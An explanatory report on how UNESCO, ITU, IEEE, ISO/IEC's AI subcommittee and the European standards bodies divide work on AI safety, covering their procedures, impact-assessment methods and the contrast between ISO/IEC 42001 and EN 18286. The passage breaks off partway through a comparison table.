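# How ethics bodies and technical standards bodies divide the work on AI safety

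## The bodies, their documents and their powers

Technical standards for artificial intelligence are documents in which experts agree on how to build, test, describe or manage an AI system. They are mainly used to make assessments comparable, so that a hospital in Lisbon and an auditor in Seoul can judge a system by the same criteria. Ethical recommendations are documents in which governments or professional associations agree on the values that AI should respect, such as privacy and human oversight, and on policies to protect them. Both are voluntary in most places, but they still matter because legislators who require an AI system to be "robust" or "accurate" seldom specify how to check this, so the methods for checking come from standards.

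Most of the international texts on AI come from UNESCO, ITU, IEEE, the pair ISO and IEC, and the European pair CEN and CENELEC. It is more useful to know who belongs to each organisation, who can vote, and what happens to someone who ignores its documents than to follow commentators' usual division into ethics (UNESCO) and engineering (the rest), which is roughly half right.

### UNESCO and ITU: states as members

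UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, has more than 190 member states, each with one vote in its General Conference. In November 2021 the Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a statement of values, principles and policy advice. "Recommendation" is a legal category in UNESCO's constitution. A simple majority can adopt one, whereas a convention needs two-thirds. Each member state must then submit the text to its own competent authorities within a year, but it does not have to follow it. The Recommendation places no obligations on companies, and auditors cannot certify products against it.

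The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is also a United Nations agency, with 194 member states (O'Grady, 2026, *ITU meeting in Qatar to address digital opportunities and challenges*). Its member governments meet every four years to elect the leadership and set the work programme, most recently in Doha in November 2026. There they re-elected the secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to a second term with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, 2026, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). The 179 states that took part also reached agreements on AI, resilience, connectivity and space communications (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*).

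Unlike UNESCO, ITU admits companies and universities, which pay to join the study groups that draft its standards. Most technical texts go through a fast procedure in which company members comment alongside governments. Only governments decide on texts that touch regulation or policy. ITU also calls its standards "Recommendations", which often causes confusion because they have little in common with UNESCO's. They are technical specifications, typically about networks, media or security, and bind nobody until a state writes them into law.

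### ISO, IEC and their joint committee on AI

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are associations in Geneva whose members are national standards organisations, one per country, such as ANSI for the United States and the Bureau of Indian Standards for India. Some members are government agencies and others are private. ISO and IEC run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, and in 2017 they set up a subcommittee of it for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). ANSI provides SC 42's secretariat.

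Each country has one vote in SC 42. A national body can join as a participating member (P-member), which must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings, or as an observing member (O-member), which receives the documents and may comment and attend. Companies have no vote. They send engineers to their national body, which gathers opinions in a "mirror committee" and sends one national position to Geneva. India's mirror committee for SC 42 is called LITD 30. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, individual experts work on the earliest draft, and after that countries comment through their mirror committees. A large firm can therefore have experts in several national delegations, while a small advocacy group may struggle to provide an expert for even one.

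SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020, ISO counted six published documents, 22 in development, 31 participating members and 16 observers. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 40 published documents, 61 active projects, 49 participating members, 26 observers and more than 800 individual experts by September 2025. About a third of the member countries were developing countries. In mid-2026, ISO's catalogue of the committee's work listed 43 published documents and 49 under development. The three additional publications don't account for the drop from 61 projects to 49. The most likely explanation is that the business plan counted preliminary studies, which the catalogue omits, though some projects may have lapsed.

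SC 42 drafts its documents in five working groups, which cover foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases and applications, and computational approaches. It also has six active joint working groups, each shared with another committee so that the two can write one document together. These cover software testing, health informatics, functional safety, natural language processing, conformity assessment and finance. SC 42 works more loosely with SC 27, the ISO/IEC committee on information security, through an "enhanced liaison" with no shared drafting group.

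Outside organisations can take part as liaisons. ISO lists 26 in category A, the closest form of liaison, including UNESCO, ITU, IEEE, the OECD, the European Commission and Consumers International. They cannot vote, but they can nominate experts to working groups and, under the general rules of ISO and IEC, formally propose a new standard. UNESCO could therefore ask SC 42 to turn part of its Recommendation into a technical document. The OECD has already started a project in SC 42 this way.

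An ISO or IEC standard has no legal force of its own. Its influence comes from contracts, procurement rules and trade law. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments that regulate products should normally base their rules on the relevant international standard if there is one.

### IEEE: engineers and companies

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association with several hundred thousand individual members. Countries have no vote in its standards work. Individuals vote in their own name on some projects, and organisations, mostly companies, vote on others. In both cases, a draft needs replies from 75 per cent of the ballot group and approval from 75 per cent of those who vote for or against it. IEEE standards are voluntary, like ISO's, and regulators and buyers adopt them in much the same way.

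IEEE has published both ethical guidance and engineering standards. *Ethically Aligned Design*, whose first full edition came out in 2019, is a long book of principles and recommendations. IEEE 7000, from 2021, is a standard that sets out a process for handling ethical concerns during system design. More recent projects are technical. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an issue of the American IEC committee's magazine, *USNC Current*, three HP employees listed IEEE drafts on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision: P3709 on a framework and technical requirements, P3394 on an interface for language-model agents, and P3777 on benchmarks. The "P" marks a project that IEEE has authorised but not yet approved as a standard.

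### CEN and CENELEC: the European bodies

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including all of the EU. In June 2021 they founded a joint committee for AI, JTC 21. As with SC 42, experts join through their national body.

The final vote on a European standard gives large countries more weight than small ones. When CEN or CENELEC adopts a European standard, every member must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. ISO and IEC members have no such obligation. Europe therefore has one formal standard per subject, which is partly why EU legislators are willing to rely on these bodies.

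### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC share a rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives. ISO/IEC (2026) describe the latest edition of its first part as the first single set of procedures to cover all of both organisations. It took effect on 5 October 2026, according to 濱岡 (Hamaoka, 2026), a Japanese member of the team that maintains it. Under these rules, an International Standard goes through a fixed sequence of steps.

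A national body, a committee or a category A liaison proposes a new document and makes the case for it. The participating members then vote, normally over 12 weeks, and two-thirds of those voting must agree. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the countries in favour must also nominate experts to do the work, so a subject that members think important does not become a project if too few of them will staff it.

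A working group then writes the working draft. Its national experts take part as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries. Once they agree, the text becomes a committee draft, which goes to all participating and observing members for 8 to 16 weeks of comments. The chair then judges, usually without a vote, whether the committee has reached consensus, which the rulebook defines as general agreement in "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part" of those concerned. The committee's leadership must hear a persistent objector and try in good faith to resolve the objection, but the objector cannot veto the draft.

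At the enquiry stage, every national body of ISO and IEC, whether or not it belongs to the committee, has 12 weeks to vote on the draft (a Draft International Standard, or DIS). The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count. If SC 42's 49 participating members all voted and nobody else did, 13 negative votes with technical reasons would stop a draft. If the draft passes and needs no technical change, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it, and a six-week vote on a final draft follows under the same thresholds.

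The ballots and the shortest comment period add up to 38 weeks, not counting drafting. Under the rulebook, a project lapses automatically if it has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, although a project for an International Standard can be extended once, by up to 12 months. A preliminary study lapses if it has not become a proposal within 24 months.

An entry in SC 42's catalogue is weak evidence that the document will be ready to use soon. In mid-2026 the catalogue listed 49 unfinished items, of which 23 had not yet reached a committee draft, including the ones on reporting AI incidents and on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Twelve were at the committee stage and eight at enquiry. Five were in final approval, including standards on logging and on human oversight, and one was about to be published.

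### Requirements, guidance and reports

The finished documents differ a good deal in what they can require, and drafters signal the difference with a controlled vocabulary. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) sets out the vocabulary for European standards, which ISO and IEC also use. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. An organisation can ignore a "should" and still claim to follow the standard, but it cannot ignore a "shall" and do so.

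ISO and IEC publish four main types of document:

| Type | When a committee uses it | What it can contain | Vote needed to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | The subject is mature enough for broad agreement | Requirements, or guidance only | Two-thirds of participating members voting; at most a quarter of all votes negative |
| Technical Specification (TS) | The subject is still developing, or a draft standard failed to pass | Requirements, or guidance only | Two-thirds of participating members voting |
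| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | The market needs something urgently | Requirements, or guidance only | Simple majority of participating members voting |
| Technical Report (TR) | The committee wants to publish background, such as a survey of the state of the art | Information only, without even a recommendation | Simple majority of participating members voting |

A document labelled "International Standard" can contain either requirements or guidance. ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, sets requirements, and an outside auditor can certify an organisation against them. ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment, gives guidance, so it contains no requirements that an organisation could fail. Because ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, its requirements concern how an organisation runs its processes, and certification does not measure how any particular model performs.

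ISO/IEC rules also allow competing Technical Specifications with different technical solutions, and competing Publicly Available Specifications on the same subject, provided that none of them conflicts with an existing International Standard. This is sensible where nobody yet knows the best method, but it means that two documents from the same organisation can give a developer different guidance.

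### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

In the European Union, a voluntary standard can gain legal effect. The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. To supplement these, the European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for detailed standards in ten areas: risk management, data governance, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks that a product or organisation meets a standard or a law. A standard becomes a harmonised standard when CEN and CENELEC write it in response to such a request and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

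When the Commission cites a standard, following it brings a presumption of conformity. Suppose a company sells recruitment software and has followed a cited standard on robustness. The authorities must then presume that the software meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. A competitor may ignore the standard and still comply with the law, but it has to make its own argument that its methods are good enough. Bisconti and Galisai note that the presumption shifts the burden of evidence but does not change the legal obligation. They also stress that the presumption depends on citation, so a European standard that CEN and CENELEC have published but the Commission has not cited carries none.

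A standard goes through several checks before the Commission cites it. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and counsellors but do not draft. Each standard needs an "Annex Z" that maps its clauses to articles of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission scrutinise the mapping. The national bodies then hold an enquiry and a formal vote. After publication, the Commission makes its own assessment and decides whether to cite the standard. It expected the first AI standards from CEN and CENELEC in 2026 and would still have to assess them after that.

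The ten areas concern high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the kind used in chatbots, the Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice, which does not confer the presumption.

### The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements

European and international committees often want a standard on the same subject, and two agreements help them avoid writing it twice. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991 between CEN and ISO, one of the two leads a project and the members of both vote on the same draft in parallel, so that a single text becomes both an ISO standard and a European one. The Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 sets up a similar process for CENELEC and IEC but favors international work more strongly, because CENELEC offers new projects to IEC first. European bodies can also adopt a finished international standard whole, or refer to it in a standard of their own.

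The agreements fit AI awkwardly because SC 42 belongs to both ISO and IEC, and JTC 21 to both CEN and CENELEC, so each agreement covers half of the relationship. Even specialists describe the arrangement differently. Bisconti and Galisai present the Vienna Agreement as the route to parallel work with both ISO and IEC, while the Commission describes it, in line with its signatories, as an agreement between CEN and ISO. SC 42 listed the applicability of the two agreements among its challenges for 2024. A year later, it reported in its plan that collaboration "continues at the operational level" and that talks with the secretariats were going on, so the committees appear to be working around the problem.

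SC 42 and JTC 21 do coordinate some of their work. SC 42 sent a representative to JTC 21 in 2021, and in 2022 it set up a group to look for JTC 21 projects that the two could develop jointly (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). SC 42, JTC 21 and an IEC subcommittee also planned a joint ballot on one set of drafts for a series on functional safety.

A harder obstacle is the legal requirement that a harmonised standard match the AI Act article by article. The Commission prefers international standards where they are suitable, but SC 42 writes for countries that have no such law. For quality management, the Commission concluded that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act and asked for a separate European text. In such cases, a company that sells both in Europe and elsewhere has to deal with two documents on the same subject.

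### Why "ethics body" and "technical body" blur

UNESCO is the only organisation here that works purely as an ethics body. It publishes values, principles and policy guidance and leaves test methods to others. IEEE works on both ethics and technical standards. SC 42 has had ethics in its remit almost from the start, although it looks like the most purely technical of these bodies. At its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, it resolved to include societal concerns in its programme of work, following comments from ISO's technical management board, which approved the resolution. IEC replied that it had nothing to add because its original approval had already included societal concerns.

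The committee describes its method as translating non-technical requirements, including ethics and policy, into technical ones. UNESCO gave the keynote at the committee's plenary in April 2022 and became a formal liaison later that year.

SC 42 has taken on the subject of ethics, but mostly in the least demanding types of document. Three items in its catalogue mention ethics in their titles. One is a published Technical Report that gives an overview of ethical and societal concerns. The other two are Technical Specifications that were still drafts in mid-2026. One gives guidance on addressing such concerns, and the other provides an example template for documenting ethical issues. None of the three is an International Standard and, judging by their titles, none is a set of requirements. For a safety question, the type of document and the verbs in it are therefore a better guide than the name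 of the organisation that published it.

### Four questions for each case

The cases in the following sections run from impact assessment to the most capable general-purpose models. Four questions apply to each.

1. **Does any body have the mandate?** SC 42's scope is "Standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence", which covers nearly everything, so a formal scope proves little. Better evidence is a request from a public authority or a registered project with experts behind it. AI agents show the difference. They fall squarely within SC 42's scope, yet USNC Current reported in summer 2026 that the committee had no separate project on them and was extending existing documents.

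2. **Is a document finished?** For ISO, IEC, ITU and IEEE this means published. For a European harmonised standard it means published and cited, since the legal effect starts only with the citation.

3. **Does it set a measurable requirement?** A "shall" is necessary but does not suffice: "the organisation shall consider robustness" is a requirement that almost any paperwork can meet. The test is whether two competent assessors, looking at the same system, would have to reach the same verdict. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard for AI in general cannot fix thresholds for every sector, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define the method and sectoral ones to supply the numbers. That seems right. A missing number in a general standard is therefore a fault only if no sectoral document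 supplies it.

4. **Do several documents conflict?** Two or more bodies writing on the same question is an overlap, and an overlap can be harmless, or even useful while methods are young. It does harm when the documents make different demands, so that a developer who satisfies one has to start again for the other.

A "no" to any of the first three counts as a gap.

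## Impact assessment: UNESCO, IEEE and ISO/IEC 42005

An impact assessment is a written judgement, normally made before a system goes into use, about whom the system could harm or help, and how much. Environmental planners have used them for decades, and privacy and human rights specialists have their own versions. UNESCO, IEEE and SC 42 have each published a method for AI, so an ethics body and technical bodies have worked on the same task.

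An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. A benefits office wants software that scores each claim by how likely it is to be fraudulent. The office receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The software flags 800 of the fraudulent claims (80 per cent) and 4,950 of the honest ones (5 per cent). The office stops paying a flagged claimant until an investigator has read the file. Recent immigrants make a fifth of the claims and commit fraud no more often than anyone else, but the software flags 9 per cent of their honest claims and 4 per cent of everybody else's.

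### What the Recommendation says on safety

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the printed edition of the text adopted in November 2021, has three layers. At the top are four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make these more concrete:

- proportionality and doing no harm
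- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight
- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- awareness and literacy
- governance that includes many stakeholders and adapts over time

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence sets out actions for governments in eleven policy areas. The first is ethical impact assessment, and the others include data, gender, education, labour and health.

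The two-sentence principle on safety calls on people to avoid, address, prevent and eliminate "unwanted harms (safety risks)" and "vulnerabilities to attack (security risks)" throughout a system's life. The only means it mentions is better access to good training data, with privacy protected. The more useful safety provisions are elsewhere in the text. Under these, a human should make the final decision where the effects are irreversible or a matter of life and death. Developers should test systems that may threaten human rights before release, in real-world conditions if necessary. Governments that buy AI for welfare, policing or health care should have oversight authorities monitor its social and economic effects.

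UNESCO goes furthest in paragraph 64, where its member states called in 2021 for states and international organisations to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that assessors can determine objectively how far a system complies. The wording closely follows IEEE's description of its own transparency project, IEEE 7001, with safety added.

### UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment

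UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is the questionnaire that puts the first policy area into practice. UNESCO wrote it mainly for officials who buy AI systems for governments, though developers can use it too. Because buyers seldom know how a supplier trained its model, UNESCO suggests that officials answer what they can and send the remaining questions to bidders, whose answers can count in the choice of supplier. Officials are supposed to start the assessment at the design stage and return to it at regular intervals once the system is running.

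The first part establishes whether the project should go ahead. Our benefits office would describe the software, its purpose and any ready-made models it contains. It would have to say whether it had considered finding fraud without an algorithm, and why it preferred AI. It would also name the person with final authority, consider which perspectives its team lacks, and plan how to consult the people affected, including those with the least power to influence the design.

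This part also screens for social scoring and mass surveillance, which the Recommendation rules out. The screening is the closest the document comes to a test that a system can fail, but the questionnaire does not define social scoring. An office that ranks poor people by how suspicious they seem could answer in good faith that it does no social scoring, and a critic could disagree with equally good reason.

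The second part has seven chapters on the remaining principles, with transparency and accountability sharing one. Each chapter starts with questions about safeguards. The fairness chapter would help claimants most, because it asks whether accuracy differs between groups, and the office would have to report the 9 and 4 per cent figures. In the chapter on human oversight, the office would have to admit that the payment stops before anyone has reviewed the decision. Other questions ask whether people can appeal and how long a correction takes. A particularly good question on security asks how the office would know if someone had poisoned or corrupted the data.

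The team then lists possible harms and grades each on severity and likelihood. Severity has three components. Scale is how serious the harm is, from minor to catastrophic. Scope covers who suffers it and for how long. Remediability is how far the victim can return to their situation before the harm.

Suppose a false flag costs a family six weeks' rent money. On UNESCO's scale, the gravity is "serious" if the damage to their dignity and autonomy is temporary, and "critical" if it is significant and lasting. Remediability is "low" if the team treats the harm as economic loss, but "medium" if it treats it as extra costs and stress. The likelihood scale gives no numerical probabilities, and "high" means only that the harm is probable. Two careful officials could easily grade this harm differently. UNESCO acknowledges that severity depends in part on "the arbitrary judgement of project teams".

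There is also no rule for combining the grades, and no combination obliges the office to stop. The team must, however, write down which extreme cases would justify switching the system off immediately. This is useful because such a limit is easier to set before launch than in the middle of a scandal. But the office sets its own limit, and outsiders may not see it, because UNESCO only encourages governments to publish the completed form.

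### The Readiness Assessment Methodology

UNESCO's second tool, the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), assesses countries on five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. Some of its questions bear directly on the benefits office, such as whether the government tells people when it uses AI to profile them in public services, and whether the national AI strategy requires impact assessments before deployment in certain fields. Others seem remote from ethics, such as how many Kaggle grandmasters the country has per head of population (grandmasters are the top-ranked users of Kaggle, a site for data science competitions).

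The process has seven steps. UNESCO first identifies a country, often at the government's request. It then secures political support while setting up a national team of officials, academics, civil society and business. The third step is to hire a local consultant or partner, if the budget allows, to coordinate the work. A launch event follows, with training and an agreed plan. At a mid-term workshop the team looks for missing data, and at a concluding workshop it presents a draft country report. UNESCO also introduces the Ethical Impact Assessment at the concluding workshop, so the two tools are meant to connect. Finally, UNESCO publishes the report, with a roadmap of the institutions and rules the country still needs.

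Countries cannot fail UNESCO's assessment, and UNESCO stresses that it does not intend to rank them, which probably makes governments more willing to take part. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) quotes a figure from UNESCO's social sciences directorate, which puts the number of countries it has worked with at almost 60, most of them African, Caribbean or Latin American. That figure covers countries at any stage, so the number of finished reports is presumably lower. It is still the best evidence of uptake for any of the documents in this case, but it concerns the tool that does not examine AI systems.

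### IEEE 7000: from values to requirements

IEEE 7000 is for the people who design the system. Its premise is that engineers can trace ethical values through a project, from the first specification to the final test, as they do other requirements. It applies to systems of all kinds, not only AI. A project team carries it out, and one member, the "value lead", guides the discussion of ethics. The standard describes five processes, which would run roughly as follows for the fraud software.

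1. **Exploring the context.** The team describes how the software will operate and who has a stake in it. That includes people who never touch it, such as claimants' children.
2. **Eliciting and ranking values.** The team asks stakeholders what the system could do to the things they care about. It has to look at this from several ethical traditions: the consequences for everyone affected, the effect on people's character, and the duties that people owe each other. Suppose that security of income comes out on top.
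3. **Defining requirements.** The team turns each important value into an "ethical value requirement", and then into requirements for the system. Security of income might become "no claimant loses money because of a score alone". The matching system requirement would be that the software has no technical means of stopping a payment.
4. **Designing by risk.** The team examines what could defeat each requirement and chooses controls. A caseworker might stop every flagged payment by hand, for instance, so the team could demand a written reason for each stop.
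5. **Managing transparency.** Throughout the project, the team tells stakeholders how it has dealt with their concerns.

The main record is a value register, which links each value to the requirements that follow from it. Years later, an engineer who wants to add automatic suspension can use it to look up which commitment the change would break.

An organisation can fail IEEE 7000, because its processes contain obligatory tasks. An assessor who finds no register, or no consultation of stakeholders, has grounds to reject a claim of conformity. The assessor has much less basis for judging the result, because the team, rather than the standard, decides how far the rate of false flags may differ between groups. Our software has a gap of five percentage points, so it passes if the team allows six and fails if the team allows only two. IEEE 7000 is also of limited help to an office that buys a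 finished product, because by then the supplier has made most of the choices.

ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, through their committee on software and systems engineering. They therefore already had a related standard from another committee when SC 42 finished its document on impact assessment three years later.

IEEE has developed a set of more specific standards around the same idea. In a note to its readiness questionnaire, UNESCO listed ten IEEE projects that were active in 2023, on subjects such as algorithmic bias, students' data, nudging, fail-safe design, and machines that imitate empathy. IEEE has since finished several, including IEEE 7003 on bias, which gives the designers of the fraud software a process for finding unwanted differences between groups.

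IEEE 7001, on transparency, defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences, including users, the general public and accident investigators. An assessor can determine which level a system has reached, and a buyer can require a particular level in a contract. This meets UNESCO's request in paragraph 64, but only for transparency.

### ISO/IEC 42005: guidance for any organisation

SC 42 developed ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), published in May of that year. ISO (2025) recommends the 39-page document to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. It sells the document for 181 Swiss francs, while UNESCO offers its questionnaire free under an open licence.

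ISO/IEC 42005 advises organisations on how to set up a procedure for impact assessments and what to record in each one. The record covers the system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, data, models, the places and languages of deployment, the people affected, benefits and harms, failures, and countermeasures. The standard also includes a taxonomy of harms and benefits and an example template.

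In ISO/IEC's final draft (2025), circulated in January, the organisation "should" document its process, assign responsibilities and decide when to carry out assessments. CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's summary for clients, says organisations "must" do several of these things. That misreads a guidance document, though contracts and courts may come to treat its recommendations as requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, does require certified organisations to assess impacts, so an auditor can object if there is no assessment at all.

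The supplier of the fraud software and the benefits office could each do an assessment describing its own role. Two elements of the ISO/IEC draft would help claimants. The first is the concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the developer did not intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour, such as a tired caseworker treating a high score as proof of fraud. The second is a list of changes that should prompt the organisation to consider a new assessment. If the office extended the software from housing benefit to disability benefit, the intended use would change, and the office should do the new assessment before the extension.

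The weak point is the procedure for deciding which systems need a full assessment. An organisation may limit full assessments to "high-risk" systems, in which case it should document its own definition of the term. Our supplier could argue that the score only advises an investigator, classify the software as low-risk and stop after a short screening. CMS reports that organisations should base the related thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses on the law, stakeholders' expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art. This guidance would help a conscientious company, but a less careful one could satisfy it by writing a single paragraph.

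| | UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment | IEEE 7000 | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries it out | A public buyer, with help from the supplier | The team designing the system | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI |
| When | From the design stage, then at intervals | From concept through design | When the organisation decides, and after major changes |
| Main record | Questionnaire with graded harms and benefits | Register linking values to requirements | Documented procedure and a report on each system |
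| Grounds for failure | Use for social scoring or mass surveillance | A missing step or record | None |
| Who decides how much harm is acceptable | The buyer | The design team | The organisation |

### What the benefits office answers three times

If the supplier follows IEEE 7000 and the office completes both of the other assessments, together they answer the same five questions three times: what the system is for, whom it affects, what could go wrong for them, what will reduce the harm, and who is responsible. The answers should be nearly identical, but someone has to rewrite them for each format. This is a nuisance for a large ministry, but in a small town it could take up the time that staff needed for testing the software.

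Some of the repetition comes from sensible borrowing. UNESCO called the field "already rather crowded" in 2023 and took a classification of AI systems from the OECD and several tables from the Alan Turing Institute in London. ISO/IEC devote an annex to aligning their assessment with other kinds. Some of the two organisations' terminology still differs. EIA stands for an ethical impact assessment at UNESCO and an environmental one in the ISO/IEC draft, although UNESCO is a liaison of SC 42.

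Each method also covers something the others don't. UNESCO makes the office justify using AI at all. With IEEE 7000, the designers have to show which feature protects which value, and with ISO/IEC 42005, the office has a list of events that should prompt it to review the assessment. But an office could complete all three and switch the software on without learning whether 4,950 wrongly flagged people is too many. It would have described these people, graded the harm to them and named a responsible manager.

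### Different users, or a choice of the mildest?

The case for several methods is that they serve people with different knowledge and powers. A procurement officer cannot build a value register for software that a supplier finished last year, but can refuse to buy it. An engineer can redesign the software but has no say in whether the state should look for fraud this way. A company with forty AI systems mainly needs a consistent procedure. A single document for all three would probably be very long or very vague. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a dissertation comparing the EU, the United States, China and IEEE, likewise treats IEEE's standards as a complement to regulation and proposes combining elements of each approach.

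The argument against letting organisations choose is that they will pick the least demanding assessment. A supplier that would rather not discuss alternatives to AI can offer an ISO/IEC 42005 report instead of UNESCO's questionnaire. The report has a well-known name on it, and the buyer may not realise that no one can fail this standard. The screening step may also make the report very short.

The risk depends largely on who chooses the method. If a buyer names it in the tender, the supplier cannot pick an easier one. The risk is greatest when an organisation assesses its own system for its own purposes, such as a benefits office that wants to cut fraud. The objection is right about such cases, but it would be stronger if one of the methods set strict requirements for results. Even an office that picked the most demanding of the three would still decide for itself how many false accusations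 to accept.

It is hard to establish whether organisations pick the mildest method, because so few assessments are public. ISO's listing (2025) in an Irish online shop for standards shows that the Danish and American standards bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42005. This formal acceptance does not show how many companies have used the standard, or how well. Du's comparison does not settle the question either, because it counts how often official documents mention various mechanisms. The strongest evidence would be a set of completed assessments of similar systems under different methods, with a record of what each office changed as a result. If public bodies had to publish their assessments, such a set would exist within a few years.

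### The four questions

The mandate for impact assessment is clear. UNESCO's member states asked for an assessment methodology in the Recommendation, and IEEE and SC 42 registered projects and found experts to staff them.

All three methods are published, but none has special legal force in the EU. The AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights, but impact assessment is not one of the ten areas in which the Commission has asked for European standards. The benefits office therefore cannot expect a presumption of conformity from using any of these methods.

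**Measurable requirements.** Assessors can check for missing steps under IEEE 7000, but none of the three methods gives them a common measure of acceptable harm. A sectoral standard could supply one, but none of SC 42's joint working groups covers welfare or public administration. For benefit claims, the limit on harm will more likely have to come from national law, a court or an audit office. Standards bodies could take a more modest step themselves, along the lines of IEEE 7001, by defining levels of protection against wrongful decisions and leaving each government to choose the level it requires.

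The assessment methods overlap a good deal but do not seriously conflict, since satisfying one does not mean violating another. However, offices that use more than one have to repeat paperwork. UNESCO and SC 42 could remove much of it by agreeing on a table that shows which of UNESCO's questions an ISO/IEC 42005 report already answers.

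## Quality management: ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standard EN 18286

An impact assessment examines a particular system, while quality management concerns how the organisation behind it works, including who approves a design, who tests it, what happens to complaints, and how managers learn that something has gone wrong. Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. The Act calls an organisation that uses the system a deployer.

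SC 42 published its standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, six months before the EU adopted the Act. It was therefore the obvious candidate for Article 17, but the Commission turned it down. JTC 21 instead wrote a European standard, EN 18286, which gained legal effect in October 2026.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO's other management system standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality. An organisation first works out what it does with AI, which laws and expectations apply, and which parts of its business the management system will cover. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The organisation then sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its AI risks against them and decides how to treat those that are too high. An annex lists 38 reference controls on matters such as data quality, suppliers and the reporting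 of concerns, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. It then monitors the results, audits itself, reports to management and corrects any problems.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and marks down CVs with long gaps. This hurts parents who stayed at home with young children. An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 would check whether the company had assessed this effect, who had accepted it and whether the company was following its own plan, but would not test the ranking. A company that recorded the effect, judged it acceptable under its own criteria and reviewed it every year could probably keep its certificate.

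### The Commission's objection

The European Commission explained its refusal in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the EU's administration. The Commission said it had found "foundational differences" between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system.

ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, whether good or bad. The recruitment company could therefore list both "a rival launches first" and "the software rejects good candidates who took parental leave" in its risk register, because both threaten its objectives. It might well spend more on the first. CEN's October 2025 enquiry draft of EN 18286 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Harm covers injury, interference with fundamental rights, and damage to health, property or the environment.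 Under this definition, the company would remove the rival's launch from the register but keep the rejected candidates, even if rejecting them cost it nothing.

The contrast is less stark than the Commission's wording suggests. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to consider consequences for individuals and societies, and to take account of their impact assessments when they assess risk. But each organisation chooses its own criteria for what risk it will accept. The provider also first judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable under the Act, but an authority can disagree and order the product off the market. A certificate based on the provider's own criteria would be poor evidence in such a dispute. The refusal therefore seems right for Article 17, but it does not make ISO/IEC 42001 less useful in countries without such a law.

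### What EN 18286 does differently

EN 18286 uses ISO's vocabulary, with changes where the Act required them. ISO defines quality as how well something fulfils requirements, including customers' expectations. CEN's enquiry draft added the word "regulatory", so that quality means fulfilling the legal requirements that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A product can therefore have excellent quality in this sense even if customers find it slow and unattractive.

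The draft requires a written strategy for regulatory compliance. The provider has to identify every legal requirement that applies to its systems and show how it will meet each one. For the Act's technical requirements, such as human oversight and accuracy, it can use cited harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts), other standards, or its own solution. Our recruitment company could develop its own method for testing whether the ranking is fair, but it could not postpone meeting the accuracy requirement.

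Further clauses cover suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The draft also separates two kinds of risk that ISO/IEC 42001 allows a company to treat together. One clause covers risks to the management system, such as losing the only employee who understands the test procedure. Another, under product realisation, covers risks from the AI.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 (enquiry draft) |
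|---|---|---|
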